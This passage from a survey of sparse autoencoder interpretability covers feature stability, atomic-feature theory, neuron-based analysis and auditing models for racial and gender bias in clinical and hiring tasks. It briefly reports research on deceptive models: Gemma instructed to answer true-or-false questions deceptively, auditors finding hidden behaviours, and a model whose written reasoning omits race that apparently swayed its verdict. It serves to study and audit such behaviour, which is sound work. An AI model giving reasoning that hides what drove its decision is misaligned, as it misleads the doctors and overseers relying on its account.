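An objective with an L1 penalty can favour the same wrong dictionary every time, so the features it finds repeatedly are not necessarily the truest ones. In the absorption example, the entry along a + b has the lower penalty whatever the seed, so it should keep coming back. Reappearance shows that the activations and the objective together determine a feature, but not that the model uses that feature as a unit.

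In the main TopK setting, more training reduced the unstable share at first, but the share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* points out that even SAEs with similar dictionaries can assign different strengths to the same activation. This is awkward for auditors because they read those strengths.

### Features in models that have learned nothing

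Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used a harsher control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of a similar size and trained SAEs on the activations of the randomised models. Another language model wrote an explanation of each feature. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens.

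In many settings, the explanations scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. The gap was narrow in Pythia-6.9B and wider in smaller models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who found a clear difference in their one-layer model.

Random models can produce interpretable features because their input already has structure. The word "cat" enters the model as the same vector each time, and random layers transform it the same way, so an SAE can learn a feature for "cat" even though the model has learned nothing about cats. In a second control, Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, and the scores fell to about chance.

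The random models lacked abstraction. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew with depth, while in random models most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer. A feature like the one for code errors in Claude 3 Sonnet, which covered very different mistakes, is therefore hard to explain as a by-product of the input, much more so than a feature for the word "she".

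Gerasimov and colleagues ran a similar test with GPT-2. When they randomised the model, the share of stable features fell sharply, but the explanations could still score well. The random-model results are strong evidence against relying on explanation scores, but not against all features. Training a second SAE on a randomised copy of the model is a useful check for an audit that relies on such scores.

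### Concepts that need more than one direction

Joshua Engels and colleagues argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some concepts need several dimensions. Days of the week are a natural example because they form a cycle. Suppose a model places them at equal distances around a circle, starting with Monday at 0 degrees:

day d → (cos(360° × d/7), sin(360° × d/7))

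Tuesday is then at about 51 degrees and Sunday at about 309. Both have a first coordinate of 0.62, so the first direction alone can't tell them apart. Any other single direction has a similar problem, because locating a point on the circle takes two coordinates.

An SAE can still rebuild the circle by placing several entries around it, but nothing determines their exact angles. One seed might give a feature centred on Monday, and another a feature halfway between Monday and Tuesday. Paulo and Belrose mention this as a possible reason for instability, and Gerasimov and colleagues tested a version of it with artificial data. They gave an SAE 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. Across seeds, the unrelated features reappeared almost every time, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the SAEs had learned something about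 the plane itself.

The unstable features of GPT-2 also occupy a similar region of activation space from one seed to the next. However, this region effectively spans about 60 per cent of the dimensions, far more than a plane would. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results support this explanation but do not prove that it accounts for every unstable feature.

For an audit, treating a group of related features as one subspace may be safer than picking the single feature with the best label. Age, for instance, could lie along a curve, with separate features for children, adults and old people.

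### The case for atomic features

The most ambitious reply to these objections is that the model has fixed basic features, and that small or badly tuned SAEs find mixtures of them. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) start from the linear representation hypothesis. They assume that every representation is a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large set, and that the weights can be recovered from the sum. They call the directions in this set atoms.

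Peng and colleagues prove that if such a stock exists, and its atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations, any smaller dictionary that still describes every representation exactly must use at least twice as many entries as the original for some representations. They compare this to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might coin one word for the pair, but would then need a clumsy expression for a tree standing alone. Separate words work better when the situations vary.

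A real SAE has fewer entries than there are atoms and describes the activations only approximately. The theory's central result, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which atom i occurs, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms rarer than the m most common ones. An SAE with m entries that comes reasonably close to the lowest possible error will approximately recover atom i if

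pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m. A larger dictionary leaves fewer atoms in the tail, so T(m) falls and rarer atoms pass the test. As the dictionary grows, it should therefore keep the common atoms it has already found and add rarer ones.

The guarantee is fairly weak. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the number guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary size, m. For a dictionary of 131,072 entries, that number is some multiple of 362. SAEs recovered a much larger share in simulations. The theorem also assumes that any two atoms sometimes occur apart, and that the researcher has chosen the right number of active features. A separate theorem covers pairs of general and specific concepts, where the specific one never occurs without the general one.

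Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. The team trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on the vectors of 90 million texts.

| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Many features of a small SAE reappear in every larger one | SAEs with 4,096 entries against five larger sizes | 73% of directions persisted in the Google model and 69% in the other |
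| SAEs trained on different texts share features | SAEs with 16,384 entries, trained on five collections of text | 26–59% of directions matched |
| Large SAEs recover both general and specific concepts | Word beginnings, places and biological species | Average recovery was best with 65,536 or 131,072 entries |

Some overlap between collections of text would be expected if the texts were similar, so the team used principal component analysis (PCA) as a baseline. Its axes matched in at most 15 per cent of cases, and in most comparisons hardly at all. The SAE features are therefore much less tied to a particular collection of text than the PCA axes are.

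The result for persistence is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that overlap between seeds falls as dictionaries grow, although the two seem to conflict. A larger SAE may contain more reproducible features in total but a smaller share of them, because its many additional rare features are less reproducible. For example, 42 per cent of 32,768 features is about 14,000, and 30 per cent of 131,072 is about 39,000. These figures come from different models, so they only illustrate the point.

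### Does absorption go away?

The theory predicts that a general feature lost to splitting or absorption should return in a large enough SAE. With room for one entry, the SAE learns a blend that covers the whole family. With a few more, it learns blends of the general concept with each specific one, and no entry is active for the whole family. With enough entries, it can separate the general concept from the specific ones. Peng and colleagues found an example among words that begin with "a". This is how often the feature for "a" was active on four groups of such words:

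| Entries in the SAE | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The dip in the middle row resembles absorption, but the recovery in the last row may come from a larger number of active features rather than a larger dictionary. The largest SAE could use 128 features per text, while the two smaller ones could use only 32. When the team raised the smaller SAEs' limit to 128, the dip disappeared.

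Chanin and colleagues found that allowing more active features reduced absorption but eventually made the letter features less precise. In their SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, larger dictionaries had more absorption, and they concluded that adjusting size and sparsity alone would not remove it. Peng and colleagues would probably answer that those SAEs were still too small or too sparse. They may be right, but nobody can yet reliably tell when the number of active features is right, so researchers can always blame a failure on the settings.

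The larger gap is between embedding models and the residual stream. An embedding summarises a whole text, while the residual stream also carries information that the model uses only for its next computation. Peng and colleagues call residual streams a natural next test. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) offers some encouraging evidence from a chemistry model. Over 80 per cent of the features from the model's first layer reappeared in an SAE twice as large, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. The correspondence was weaker in later layers, where abstract concepts are more likely to be found.

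Peng and colleagues also respond to the argument from circles by showing that ordinary one-directional features can produce curved shapes when their strengths vary together, and that small sets of features recover such shapes for dates and colours. Circles are therefore compatible with atomic features, but this doesn't show whether the model uses the separate features or the circle as a whole.

In the largest SAEs for the two embedding models, about 11,000 features in each dictionary, or 8 per cent, had a match in the other with an activity correlation of at least 0.7. These included features for trade tariffs and for comments in source code. Shared features can't be an accident of one model, but they could come from the structure of the texts, so they don't show what either model uses in its computation.

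The evidence for a stable core of features is good, at least for embedding models. The evidence that these features are the model's basic units is much weaker, because the theory assumes that such units exist and most of the tests measure only whether features reappear.

### The return to neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on individual neurons too early. Cammarata goes furthest in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. He helped find some of the original evidence for superposition in image models, and now thinks that he and others misread it.

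The best-known example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that 99 to 100 per cent are easy to interpret with later improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data. Such a large improvement without adding neurons suggests that a shortage of neurons was not what made the model combine unrelated things.

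Cammarata's evidence for language models is less firm. A neuron in a modern MLP can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and these two "poles" may have different jobs. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He warns that the numbers depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

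He explains much of the remaining confusion by the way neurons grow during training. One neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This explanation is plausible, but one can connect almost any two contexts with enough steps, so judging relatedness by eye is not enough. It helps to know what a neuron does in the model.

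*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to the essay, provides more of this evidence. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its neurons for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations at each step increased the model's loss by just 2.9 per cent. They then traced which parts of the model drive each neuron and which parts use its output, and grouped each neuron's activations by role. Most neurons had a single role, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

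AI agents also experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. But it only had to tell activating passages from random text, which is much easier than telling them from near misses. A stronger test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these simulated values into the model repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

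Weak activations may still matter for auditing, even though their average effect is small. A 2.9 per cent rise in average loss could come with a large change on a few kinds of text, and a bias need not depend on strong activations.

### One neuron, one contribution?

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a post from Anthropic's Fellows Program, examines a neuron's output instead of the text that activates it. An active neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled.

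Neurons in the other 99 per cent can still respond to more than one kind of text. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for a question about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and for one about the author of a Gospel (John the evangelist), and it promoted the token "John" in both cases. This neuron seems to mix unrelated things when judged by its inputs, but it has one clear effect on the output. Earlier researchers mostly looked at inputs, so their observations and the 1 per cent figure can both be correct.

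Shone and Dunlap read the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates a direction inside the model into words by averaging how small changes at one layer affect the model's later output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some text positions add a lot of noise to this average, and they offer an improved version. The 1 per cent figure therefore also depends on the method used to read the vectors. If part of a neuron's output doesn't translate clearly into words, this approach could miss a second concept.

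Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' output vectors to other layers and found that the vectors kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. Both results suggest that neurons can be useful even when no single neuron contains the whole answer.

These findings have some precedent. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which used probes on seven models, found sparse combinations of neurons in early layers and, in middle layers, neurons that seemed dedicated to broader context. More recently, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE features.

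Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, but the "neurons" they compare with SAE features are coordinates of a layer's hidden state, not MLP neurons. They scored how well individual units separate concepts, from 0 to 1. On four kinds of news story, the coordinates in Gemma 2 2B averaged 0.37, and the features of a large SAE averaged 0.71. Their best methods for suppressing a concept also nearly always worked more precisely on SAE features. This shows that SAEs improve on hidden-state coordinates, but not that they improve on MLP neurons.

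### Directions without a dictionary

All of this is compatible with the existence of concept directions. Every MLP neuron has one, the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream. The neuron researchers dispute that anyone needs to train an SAE to find useful directions. Cammarata also disputes that networks combine unrelated concepts in one neuron because they have too few neurons to give each concept its own.

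Some directions must overlap even if he is right. So many neurons write to a deep model's residual stream that their output vectors can't all be perpendicular, however clean each neuron is. Clean neurons would therefore make the MLP easier to read without removing interference from the stream.

Probes, difference-in-means directions and steering don't depend on the outcome either, because none of them needs an SAE. Newer tools avoid the choice between neurons and dictionary entries in other ways. For example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes autoencoders that translate activations into text.

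SAE features remain useful as hypotheses. The claim that a model represents gender along some direction is much stronger if an SAE trained with another seed, a probe or a group of neurons yields the same direction, and if changing the model's activations along that direction changes its answers. This agreement is better evidence than any label because the methods have different weaknesses. A claim about one feature in one SAE is much weaker, particularly if it relies on the feature being inactive.

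In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training. An auditor with access to a model's weights already has its neurons, so they are an easy way to check an SAE feature, though not an automatic replacement for one.

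## Can sparse features reveal that a model relies on race or gender?

Sparse features can reveal that a model associates a racial group with crime or drug use, but it is much harder to show that a particular decision depends on that association. The most detailed evidence on both points comes from a study of hospital notes, in which a feature for Black patients was also active on mentions of cocaine and prison. Removing it and similar features barely changed the model's clinical judgements.

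### Three things a "bias feature" can be

People use "bias feature" for three different things. Group features, such as the "woman" feature in Pythia, respond to text about a kind of person. Other features respond to discussion of prejudice, including text that condemns it. Stereotype features respond to text that ties a group to a trait, such as women to housework.

A model needs group features just to get pronouns right, so finding one is not evidence of bias. A feature for discussion of prejudice could well be active when a model processes a company's equal opportunities policy. A stereotype feature does suggest that the model has learned a prejudiced association, but the model may use it mainly to recognise prejudice in what people write.

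Templeton and colleagues list example features from the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. One, labelled "gender bias awareness", is active on remarks such as "female nurses outnumber male nurses by about ten to one", so it belongs with discussion of prejudice. Others have descriptions that sound like stereotypes, such as "racist claims about crime" or a mention of Muslims in connection with terrorism. But Claude wrote most of these descriptions, and they are too vague to show whether a feature linking Muslims to terrorism, for example, is active on bigoted posts, on articles criticising those posts, or on both. Descriptions of the same feature also differ. Templeton and colleagues describe one as treating certain traits and roles as inherently masculine or feminine, while Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* lists it under "Gender stereotypes, sexist beliefs".

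Steering with the "gender bias awareness" feature made Claude's answer both more stereotyped and more critical of stereotypes. Asked to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and", Claude normally offered five completions, three with "she" and two with "he". With the feature fixed at five times its maximum, it replied that the sentence usually takes a feminine pronoun, gave only feminine examples, and added that this was an example of how stereotypes influence language. Anthropic later found that raising a feature for discussions of gender bias also increased measured gender bias, so a label like "awareness" is a poor guide to what a feature does.

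The dictionary wasn't essential for this result. For gender bias, plain subtraction steered Claude about as well as the feature did, though this was true of only two of the seven concepts the team compared.

The team also fixed a feature for hatred and slurs at 20 times its maximum activation, and Claude alternated between writing racist rants and expressing disgust at itself for them. They caution that this does not mean the model would say racist things in normal operation. In a footnote that is probably more relevant to auditing, they report that the text that activates such features most strongly is often openly racist, but weaker activity sometimes accompanies subtler discrimination. A hiring decision is much more likely to involve the subtle kind, and the usual way of naming features ignores weak activity.

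### Gender in a model trained on 37 novels

Nobody could read all the text Claude was trained on, so it is hard to check where its associations came from. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a model on 37 closely read novels by ten women, including Jane Austen, the Brontës and George Eliot. The model had eight layers and learned from about 7.6 million tokens. It wrote convincing period dialogue but could not stay coherent for long.

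The researchers trained one sparse autoencoder on each layer, with up to 4,480 features and 50 active at a time. They ran 665 short prompts through the model, each labelled with one or more of 11 concepts, such as male, female, family, marriage, wealth and duty. For each feature and concept, they ranked the prompts by how strongly each one activated the feature and calculated the average precision. Average precision is 1 if every prompt labelled with the concept ranks above all the others. A random ranking scores roughly the share of prompts labelled with the concept.

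The best detector was a feature for "male" in layer 6, with an average precision of 0.74. Most features were far less precise, and the mean score for a feature's best-matching concept was 0.22 to 0.27, depending on the layer. Gender, family and marriage often shared features at every depth. In later layers, marriage also shared many features with wealth and society but few with love, which fits the portrayal of marriage as an economic arrangement in these novels.

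Mahran and Simbeck conclude that the model represents "male" more separately, while "female" is connected to nearly everything else. They speculate that this comes from the novels' female point of view. The evidence for the difference is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The most precise detectors were for "male", but the share of features with no second concept was about 8 per cent among both the mainly male features (6 of 74) and the mainly female ones (10 of 121). Training the same model on novels by men would be a better test.

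The prompts also explain some of the overlap. The phrase "His wife" counts as male, female and marriage, so a feature for the word "wife" automatically connects the three concepts. Mahran and Simbeck acknowledge that their results depend on the chosen concepts, and that short prompts captured "class" and "scandal" poorly.

They found more selective features in later layers, rising from 4 in layer 1 to 147 in layer 7, and the later features were more often mixed. But the later SAEs had larger dictionaries, and the activation threshold for counting a feature was the same at every layer. Activations usually grow with depth, so later features would have passed this threshold more easily.

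The study is good evidence that a model's features reflect themes in its training text. However, it did not test any of the model's decisions, and a model trained on Austen that associates marriage with money is accurately reflecting a theme of her novels.

### Finding a race feature in hospital notes

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, tested what a race feature responds to and what effect it has. They used the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, with a public SAE of about 16,000 features for the middle layer of each. They ran the models on discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital, for adults who had reported their race as Black or white. Only 4.3 per cent of the summaries mentioned race.

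A note has many tokens, and each feature has a strength at every one of them. Ahsan and Wallace kept only the highest strength of each feature, so that each note became a single list of numbers z₁ to zₙ. They then trained a probe to estimate the probability that the patient was Black:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

The weights w show how much each feature contributes. Training penalised large weights, which pushed many to zero and left a short list of useful features. This is called a sparse probe, and it is a convenient way to search a dictionary because the researcher needs to know only each patient's race, not which words or features might reveal it.

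In both models, the feature with the largest weight was one for the term "African-American". Used alone, it separated Black from white patients with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. This means that, for a randomly chosen pair of one Black and one white patient, the feature is more active for the Black patient 63 or 72 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The correlation seems fairly modest, though Ahsan and Wallace call it strong.

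The score alone also doesn't show that the feature picks up indirect clues. Suppose it responded only to explicit mentions of race, and all of these were in Black patients' notes. The score would then depend heavily on the mix of patients. If half of the patients were Black, 8.6 per cent of their notes would activate the feature, giving an AUROC of about 0.54. If only a tenth were Black, 43 per cent of their notes would activate it, giving an AUROC of about 0.72.

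Many of the passages that activated the feature most strongly contained "Black" or "African-American", as expected. Others mentioned preterm labour or gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy), which are more common among Black patients in the United States. But the feature also activated strongly on mentions of cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature with a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, so the association is not unique to Gemma.

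This means the feature represents both a group and a stereotype about it, although its label mentions only the group. However, attention moves information between tokens, so the feature could be active on "cocaine" partly because the same note had already described the patient as Black. Comparing the same sentence in notes with and without a mention of race would show how much the mention contributes. Examples of strong activation also don't show how often the feature is active on cocaine or prison in general.

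### Labels from the wrong kind of text

The public labels for these features come from general text, and some could have misled Ahsan and Wallace because they made no sense in a hospital. Feature 14880 in the smaller model had the label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in discharge summaries it was often active on heart-valve replacements and tube changes. Another feature's public label was about highway development, but the feature was active on words like "bypass", and its new label was about blood flow.

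The old labels fit the sampled examples but were too narrow. A feature for replacing worn-out parts could be active on both brake pads and heart valves, but a label based on a sample of car repairs would cover only the brake pads. The post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* similarly criticises labels based only on a feature's strongest examples.

To get better labels, Ahsan and Wallace repeated the usual labelling procedure with clinical passages. They then tested each label on other passages, including some that activated its feature weakly. An auditor should do the same with text from the task being audited. Searching the public labels for medical concepts would have missed the valve feature, and a race feature with an unhelpful label would be just as easy to miss.

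New labels can still be wrong. One described a feature in the larger model as responding to patients who are Russian or speak Russian, but Ahsan and Wallace checked the text by hand and found that it responded to ethnicity in general. They could not find a middle-layer feature in either model that responded only to "white" as a race, because the candidates were also active on phrases such as "white blood cell".

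### Raising the feature

To find out whether the Black feature influences answers, Ahsan and Wallace gave the models short accounts of 500 patients' hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The answer had to begin with the patient's race, followed by "yes" or "no" and the reasoning. They then raised the feature:

new strength = old strength + α × strength of the most active feature

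In the smaller model α was 0.03, so if the most active feature had a strength of 200, the researchers added 6 to the Black feature. In the larger model α was 0.06. For comparison, they did the same with features for white people, which they had to take from later layers.

| Result of steering | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of "yes" answers, Black feature | +0.51 | +0.80 |
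| Change in rate of "yes" answers, white feature | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| Answers stating that the patient is Black, Black feature | 100% | 78% |
| Answers stating that the patient is white, white feature | 80% | 100% |

Raising the Black feature increased the share of patients classified as at risk by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Steering the white features changed the share only slightly, so it's unlikely that steering simply makes the models answer "yes". The comparison isn't perfect, because a change at a later layer has fewer layers left in which to affect the answer.

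Ahsan and Wallace used 100 other patients to choose a value of α that gave a high rate of "yes" answers while the text still read naturally. The results therefore show how strongly the feature can influence the model, but not how much it contributes in ordinary use.

The paper also describes the experiment as changing only the patient's race, which is doubtful. The feature is active on gunshot wounds and arrests as well as on "African-American", so raising it may suggest violence directly. The larger model's results are some evidence of this. Its rate of "yes" answers rose by 80 percentage points, but only 78 per cent of its answers stated that the patient was Black, so it judged at least a few patients "belligerent" without describing them as Black. The association is troubling either way, but the experiment doesn't show that the model would give a different answer if a doctor changed "white"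 to "Black" in the note.

Ahsan and Wallace searched both models' written reasoning for words such as "African", "Black" and "racial" and found none. In one case, the smaller model began its answer by stating that the patient was African American, changed its verdict from "no" to "yes", and then cited stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication in its reasoning. Because the reasoning came after the verdict, it may have justified the verdict rather than produced it. Either way, a doctor who read the reasoning would not learn that race had influenced the verdict.

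An auditor doesn't need to look inside a model to find a bias that its reasoning doesn't mention. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automatic method that changes a detail of the input, checks whether the model's decision changes, and checks whether its reasoning mentions the detail. Sparse features could help explain a bias found this way.

### Removing the feature

Ahsan and Wallace next tried ablation. They asked the models to invent a short case description of a patient with a given condition, including the patient's race, and repeated this 500 times per condition. This is the share of invented patients who were Black:

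| Condition and model | No intervention | Black feature ablated | Anti-bias prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse (2B) | 88% | 46% | 64% |
| Gestational hypertension (2B) | 85% | 52% | 71% |
| Uterine fibroids (9B) | 99% | 73% | 84% |

The anti-bias prompt was an instruction to avoid demographics that merely reflect stereotypes. Ablating one feature reduced the share by an average of 34 percentage points, about twice as much as the prompt did. But nearly half of the invented cocaine users were still Black, so the connection did not depend on that feature alone.

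Race is sometimes relevant in medicine, so Ahsan and Wallace did not want to remove it from the model altogether or force equal rates for all groups. For their realistic tests, they chose tasks in which race should not matter because the answer depends on the individual patient's record. For three conditions, they took real notes and made two versions of each, identical except that one described the patient as African-American and the other as white. The models had to decide whether the note suggested that the patient was at risk. Another 100 pairs of cases described patients in pain who should all receive medication.

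The outcome was the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", before conversion to probabilities. When this difference is 0, the two answers are equally likely. Starting from there, a gap of 0.51 between the Black and white versions of a note would raise the chance of "yes" from 50 to about 62 per cent, and a gap of 0.15 to about 54 per cent.

| Task | Model | Gap between Black and white versions | Fall in the yes-minus-no score after ablation |
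|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | 0.8% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 0.18 | 1.1% |
| Pain medication | 2B | 0.17 | 0.01% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 2.9% |
| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | 0.3% |

All five gaps were statistically significant, so the models responded to race, but the direction varied. For pain medication, where "yes" is the favourable answer, the smaller model slightly favoured Black patients and the larger one slightly favoured white patients.

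For the ablations in the last column, Ahsan and Wallace removed every race-related feature they could find, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. The scores hardly changed. Removing race features from five layers instead of one raised the largest change only from 2.9 to 3.0 per cent.

These percentages measure the change in the answers, not in the racial gap. Ablation reduced the gap by about 0.05 (roughly 10 per cent) for uterine fibroids and 0.03 (roughly 17 per cent) for gestational hypertension, and did not change it in the other three tasks. So ablation improved fairness slightly more than the percentages suggest, but still very little. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap significantly in four of the five tasks. In the cocaine task, the same instruction overcorrected and made the model more likely to say "yes" for white patients. Ahsan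 points out in Northeastern University's *New research decodes hidden bias in health care LLMs* that a model given such an instruction may still give a biased answer.

In the same article, she says the SAE lights up to indicate that "race is being factored in and it's informing the output", but the paper's results don't support such a direct reading. An active race feature shows that the model has detected race, not that race affected the decision. In the realistic tasks, the notes stated the patient's race, so the race features were presumably active, yet removing them had almost no effect on the answer.

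### Is race entangled with medical concepts?

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that the model represents race fairly compactly in simple tasks, but that in realistic ones race may be spread out and entangled with clinical concepts. For example, a feature for hypertension might also carry some information about race, and removing it would damage the model's knowledge of hypertension. The auditor would then have to check whether each clinical feature was a proxy for race, which is the kind of work an SAE is meant to reduce.

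Other studies give this explanation some support. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, looked for race in the MLP neurons of three models, using toxic statements about minorities and real clinical notes. Some of the relevant neurons promoted explicit labels such as "Asian", while others promoted countries, surnames or words related to slavery and colonialism. The indirect clues depended on the hospital. In notes that mentioned only a patient's language or country, the direction for white patients pointed towards Russia, because Russian was the most common language recorded for them. A mortgage study, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), found no race features with an SAE, even though steering showed that race could influence the decisions.

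Gender may be easier to locate. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues found that gender information was concentrated in particular MLP layers of three models, and that replacing activations there reliably changed the gender of invented patients. But that result comes partly from the same kind of simple writing task, so it doesn't show that gender would be easy to remove from a difficult clinical judgement.

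The two sets of results may differ for a simpler reason than entanglement, though entanglement is also plausible. When the model invents a patient, it has to write the patient's race, so ablating a feature for "African-American" should reduce how often it writes "Black". In the realistic tasks, race is already in the note and the model has to write "yes" or "no". Any effect of race on that answer has to pass through other computations, some of which may happen before the middle layer. Ablating the feature at that layer would then be too late, even if race was first represented in a separate form.

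The SAEs could also be at fault. With about 16,000 features, they were small compared with the dictionaries for Claude, and more specific features may have absorbed some of the information about race. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* also used SAEs of this size and mentions their limited width as a possible reason for finding nothing. Training larger SAEs on clinical text and ablating race at earlier layers would help distinguish these explanations from entanglement. Until then, the small effect of ablation is a reason not to rely on these particular features, but it isn't evidence that race is inseparable from medicine in the model.

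### Activity and influence

Hu and colleagues found a case where neurons' activity was a misleading guide to their influence. They asked models to guess a patient's race from indirect clues in a clinical note, and Llama-3.1-8B classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. During these mistakes, the neurons linked to Asian countries and languages were active, while those linked to explicit terms such as "Asian" had slightly negative activations on average. Yet interfering with the neurons for explicit terms corrected more of the mistakes, so an auditor who ranked neurons by activity would have picked the less influential group.

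Hu and colleagues argue that representing race is not inherently a problem, and that bias comes from using race where it is irrelevant. This seems right, and it means that listing a model's group features is not enough to audit it for bias. It may be more productive to start with the quality the model is supposed to judge. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) takes this approach with directions for expertise. Changing only the demographic details in a prompt changed how strongly the models' activations aligned with these directions, even in some cases where tests of the models' answers found no difference. Steering along the directions changed hiring rates, so they can affect decisions. But when the activations differ and the answers do not, the tests could have missed a bias, or the model could have not acted on the difference.

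## Is bias stored where it affects the answer?

Information about stereotypes or race is often easiest to read at a different depth from the one where it most influences a model's answer. In a study of mortgage decisions, for example, the internal representations of applicants with typically Black and typically white names differed most near the end of the model, where changing this difference had almost no effect on the decision. But problems with the methods for locating influence account for some of this apparent gap.

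### Why readable information may have no effect

Suppose the residual stream at the last token has two coordinates, and a model's preference for approving a loan is three times the first coordinate. Activations average (2, 5) for applications from one group and (2, 1) for those from another. A probe can tell the groups apart by the second coordinate, but the average preference is 6 for both.

Now suppose a middle layer does respond to the second coordinate. Changing that coordinate before this layer would change the answer, but changing it afterwards would not, even though it could stay just as readable.

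More generally, a small change δ to the activations at some layer changes the score of an answer by about g · δ, where g is the gradient, which lists how sensitive the score is to each coordinate. In the first version of the example, g is (3, 0) and the difference δ between the groups is (0, 4), so g · δ is 0. A probe's accuracy depends on how large δ is compared with the other variation among inputs, not on g.

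Several real models show this mismatch. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe was 100% accurate at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, an image-and-text model, but intervening along a related direction had its largest effect at layer 5. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches of both kinds in image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could recover the count from the object tokens, but replacing those tokens' activations didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

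The mismatch can also occur within one layer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE at layer 20 by how closely each feature's direction matched an existing probe for truth, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to the feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Ablating features that ranked high in both changed up to 27 per cent of answers, compared with 6 per cent for features that only matched the probe and 1 per cent for random ones.

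The gap was smaller, 12.2 against 8.5 per cent, when the team chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Part of the gap also came from ignoring how active each feature was. Taking activity into account when choosing features for the probe raised the share of changed answers from 6.1 to 17.6 per cent. In one test, ablating the influential features changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 the other way, so it pushed the model towards "false" without making it more truthful.

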